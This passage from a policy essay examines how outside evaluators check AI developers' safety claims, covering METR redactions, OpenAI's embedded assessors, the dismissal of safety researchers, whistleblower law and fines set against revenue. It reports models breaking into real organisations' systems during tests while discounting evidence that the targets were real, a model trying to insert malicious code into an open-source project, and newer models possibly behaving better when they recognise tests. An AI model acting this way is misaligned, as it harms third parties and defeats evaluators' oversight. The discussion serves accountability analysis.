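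Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a guide to faster AI research would help its competitors and might increase the risks that METR was assessing. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't judge how much of the missing evidence would serve as such a guide. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator or a government agency read the full version. Mowshowitz (2026) suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena it.

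An unredacted review doesn't necessarily show that a developer is open. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, so they had much less confidential information to disclose.

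Reviewers can find mistakes even with limited access. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR (2026) judged the evidence in that report inadequate to support its conclusion of very low risk, but accepted the conclusion because later tests and experience with the model supported it. A buyer who read only the conclusion would not have learned that the report's argument for it was weak.

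An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access, the first time it had done so with a frontier model. The institute had no power to require access. Anthropic did not explain its decision, and it may have had a reason unrelated to the institute's earlier findings.

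### When developer and evaluator read the same evidence differently

Some mistaken safety statements come from trusting the wrong evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September it reversed this view, concluding that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the targets were real.

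A larger fine would have done little to prevent that error, and the threat of one might have made Anthropic slower to admit it. A law on false statements should therefore be lenient toward developers who correct them quickly.

The UK institute and Anthropic later replayed a different incident, in which the Mythos 5 model had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, and newer models did so between 0 and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubted that recognising a test explained the newer models' better behaviour. The institute was unsure, because the newer models mentioned being tested far more often in its own evaluations. If Anthropic cited these figures to advertise its newer models as safer, a court would have trouble deciding whether the claim was true or false.

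### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissed researchers

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information, as Anthropic can, and can also ask an assessor to delay publication.

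Using four organisations makes OpenAI less dependent on one team's judgement, and would make it more noticeable if the company shut one out. However, all four could miss a problem that falls outside their agreed scopes. Delays would matter more for agents than for the products in earlier sections, which change more slowly. If a developer releases a new version every week, a report published two months late describes a product customers no longer use.

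An embedded assessor learns much from talking to staff, and events at OpenAI a month earlier may have made staff more cautious. On October 9 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that all three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the stated problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

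Outsiders can't tell from these accounts what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. A company has good reasons to control the sharing of secrets such as the details of its training methods, even with a trusted evaluator. But employees who read about the case may decide it is safest to tell evaluators only what a manager has approved.

SB 53's new whistleblower section might not protect such conversations. It covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the section does not list outside evaluators. If the company retaliates against an employee for a protected report, the employee can sue and recover legal fees, and the company must prove by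 clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 does not give whistleblowers a share of the penalty.

Fear of dismissal can considerably reduce the chance of detection. If it halved the 5% chance that each of the ten employees in the earlier example reports a false claim, the chance that at least one reports it would fall from about 40% to about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Developers could limit this effect by stating in their agreements with assessors which subjects staff may discuss without permission.

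### The fines against the revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The table below compares the maximum fines with revenue at that rate.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | About 23 minutes |
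| EU AI Act, misleading the Commission about a general-purpose model | 3% of annual revenue, or about $2 billion | About 11 days |

A $1 million fine is only about 18 hours' revenue even for the smallest company that California can fine, which has annual revenue of just over $500 million.

Suppose a false safety statement lets a developer of Anthropic's size release a model a week early and adds 1% to that week's revenue. The gain, G, is about $13 million, so a single $1 million fine would not deter the lie even if detection were certain. At a 10% chance of detection, the loss, L, would have to exceed $130 million to deter it. The attorney general could try to count each false statement as a separate violation, but would need more than 130 of them to impose a loss that large.

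With the EU's maximum fine, the same lie would be unprofitable on average if the chance of being fined were above about 0.6%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though, and with a fine a tenth as large, the chance would have to be above about 6%.

Besides fines, a developer that sells shares to the public risks investor lawsuits if its filings contain a materially false statement. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a 1% fall in value is a loss of billions. By putting its acceleration threshold in a securities filing, Anthropic therefore gave itself a much stronger reason to describe the threshold accurately than SB 53 does. Large customers might also leave a developer that had lied to them.

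In the first section's example, the purchasing company gained $2 million from its false claim. It has no public shareholders, and the state laws probably don't cover it. If the FTC caught it and it paid $1 million, as accessiBe did, it would still be $1 million ahead, unless its customers also left or sued.
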